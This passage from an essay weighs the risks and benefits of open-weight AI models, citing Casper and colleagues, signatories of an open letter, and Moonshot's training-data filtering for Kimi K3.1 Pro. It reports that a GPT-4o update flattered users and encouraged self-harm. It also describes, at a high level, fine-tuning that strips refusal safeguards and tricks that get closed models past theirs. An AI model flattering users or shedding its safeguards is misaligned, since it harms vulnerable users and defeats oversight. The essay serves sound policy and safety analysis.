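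The Interconnects writer, who helped build the openly documented Olmo models, expects open AI to depend increasingly on this money. Some developers are also trying licences that give them a share of revenue from products built on their models. If neither source brings in enough, open models will probably specialise in cheap, repetitive business tasks, while closed models keep the most valuable work, such as drug discovery. The writer considers this the most likely outcome. Many customers would still benefit in the way the letter describes, but the few companies Whittaker worries about would keep control of the most capable models.

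Artzi suspects that China subsidises its open-model developers as part of its industrial policy, though he stresses that outsiders can only speculate about how much. Such subsidies could let developers release free models for years without a profitable business, but users would then depend on the government's willingness to pay.

None of Oderinwale's essays takes a side on open weights. She comes closest in *From Papyrus to Preprints*, where she compares arXiv, which belongs to Cornell, with SSRN, a paper-sharing site that the publisher Elsevier bought. She finds corporate ownership more concerning because a company can use the label "free access" to hide commercial motives. The planned sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia raises a similar worry, but it was announced 21 months after she wrote the essay. She also criticizes arXiv for rejecting some papers while giving vague explanations or none.

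### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why an open-weight model is harder to make safe than a closed one. The 22 researchers who wrote it come from universities, safety organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, and include Longpre, who led the study of downloads.

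The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, watches for misuse and can ban customers. Once somebody downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor how they use it or ban them, and the user decides whether to run the filters. The refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can remove any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make this laborious.

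The developer can't take an open-weight model back either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people would have kept their copies.

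According to the same researchers, modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers have also altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, although that number doesn't measure how many people use them to cause harm.

The 25 signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they argue that closed models are dangerous too. Intruders can steal them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders never detect. If everyone relies on a handful of closed models, one failure affects many people at once. The signatories also argue that defenders need advanced AI when attackers use it, as Hugging Face's staff found when the company was broken into.

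The strongest part of this case is that open weights allow outside scrutiny, and the risk researchers accept this point. They credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A university team with the weights can examine a model's internal workings and run any tests it chooses without asking the developer's permission.

Another argument for open models is independence from suppliers. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* is partly about how users could once see and edit a model's personality, defaults and history with a little effort, and increasingly can't. It contrasts OpenOffice, which was nominally open source but never built much of a community because its design was monolithic, with Unix, which succeeded as a collaborative project even under a proprietary licence. The lesson is that people need to be able to extend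 a system without permission. Open weights only partly meet this standard, because builders can attach an adapter to a model and share it, but can't take out one section of the model and rewrite it as a programmer would with code.

The signatories go too far when they compare open weights to open-source software, where transparency has often improved security. Users install a security fix for a web browser because it protects them, but a safeguard against misuse protects other people from the user. Anyone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to keep the old version, however many researchers help improve the new one.

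They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would stop governments from banning useful models over imaginary dangers, but it's a poor fit for open models, which no one can recall once they are released. By the time a harm has been demonstrated, copies may be on thousands of computers.

Keeping models closed doesn't fully prevent misuse. People can trick closed models into harmful behaviour, and in some experiments researchers removed safeguards using fine-tuning services that closed-model companies sell. Artzi accepts that such protections fail, but compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table, and keeping it closed to locking the pistol in a cabinet. Victims can also hold the company behind a closed model liable.

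Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts open models about six months behind closed ones and describes the gap as stable for several years. On this view, if closed models are safe and open ones turn out to be dangerous, the closed ones can give people six months of warning and help them prepare. The writer is neutral on open weights and sees no need to spend political effort on banning them now.

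Casper and colleagues cite work that puts the lag at 6 to 12 months, while a Hugging Face report from the autumn of 2026, which AIAIAI.FYI lists, puts it at only 2 to 5. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in a small number, but a two-month lag would leave hospitals and power companies very little time to repair their systems, and a longer one would help only if they used the time to do so.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

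Developers can try to reduce the danger before release by leaving harmful material out of the training data. This is harder to undo than a filter that runs beside the model, which users can easily switch off, because they would have to find the missing knowledge and train the model on it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

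The removal worked, but not very well. Without it, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker cares about what the model can do, and it could still do far more than the previous model. The doubling of its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, therefore makes the removal sound more effective than it was.

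The result fits what researchers know about filtering. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and that the effect seems to last best when developers remove whole areas of science. Filtering works less well on narrower topics and on general tendencies such as rudeness. They list hacking as an open question because attack and defence are so closely linked. A model that learns from ordinary code how programs work and break has probably learned much of what an attacker needs. Removing that code too would ruin the model as a programming assistant and deprive defenders of the help the signatories want them to have.

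Filtering has other drawbacks. One method the researchers describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it threw out many harmless documents. Filters can also miss documents they should remove, and a developer may discover this only after an expensive training run.

The 81% figure also applies to the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone with the weights could fine-tune it on attack material and perhaps recover some of the lost 9.5 points. This is why the risk researchers want developers to test how a model behaves both before and after others have tampered with it.

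They also recommend releasing models in stages, so that a developer can see how people use a model and still change its release plans. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October and its weights followed on 4 November. Moonshot could have decided to keep the weights private during those twelve days. That was long enough to catch a crude problem, but a careful attacker could wait until the weights could be downloaded.
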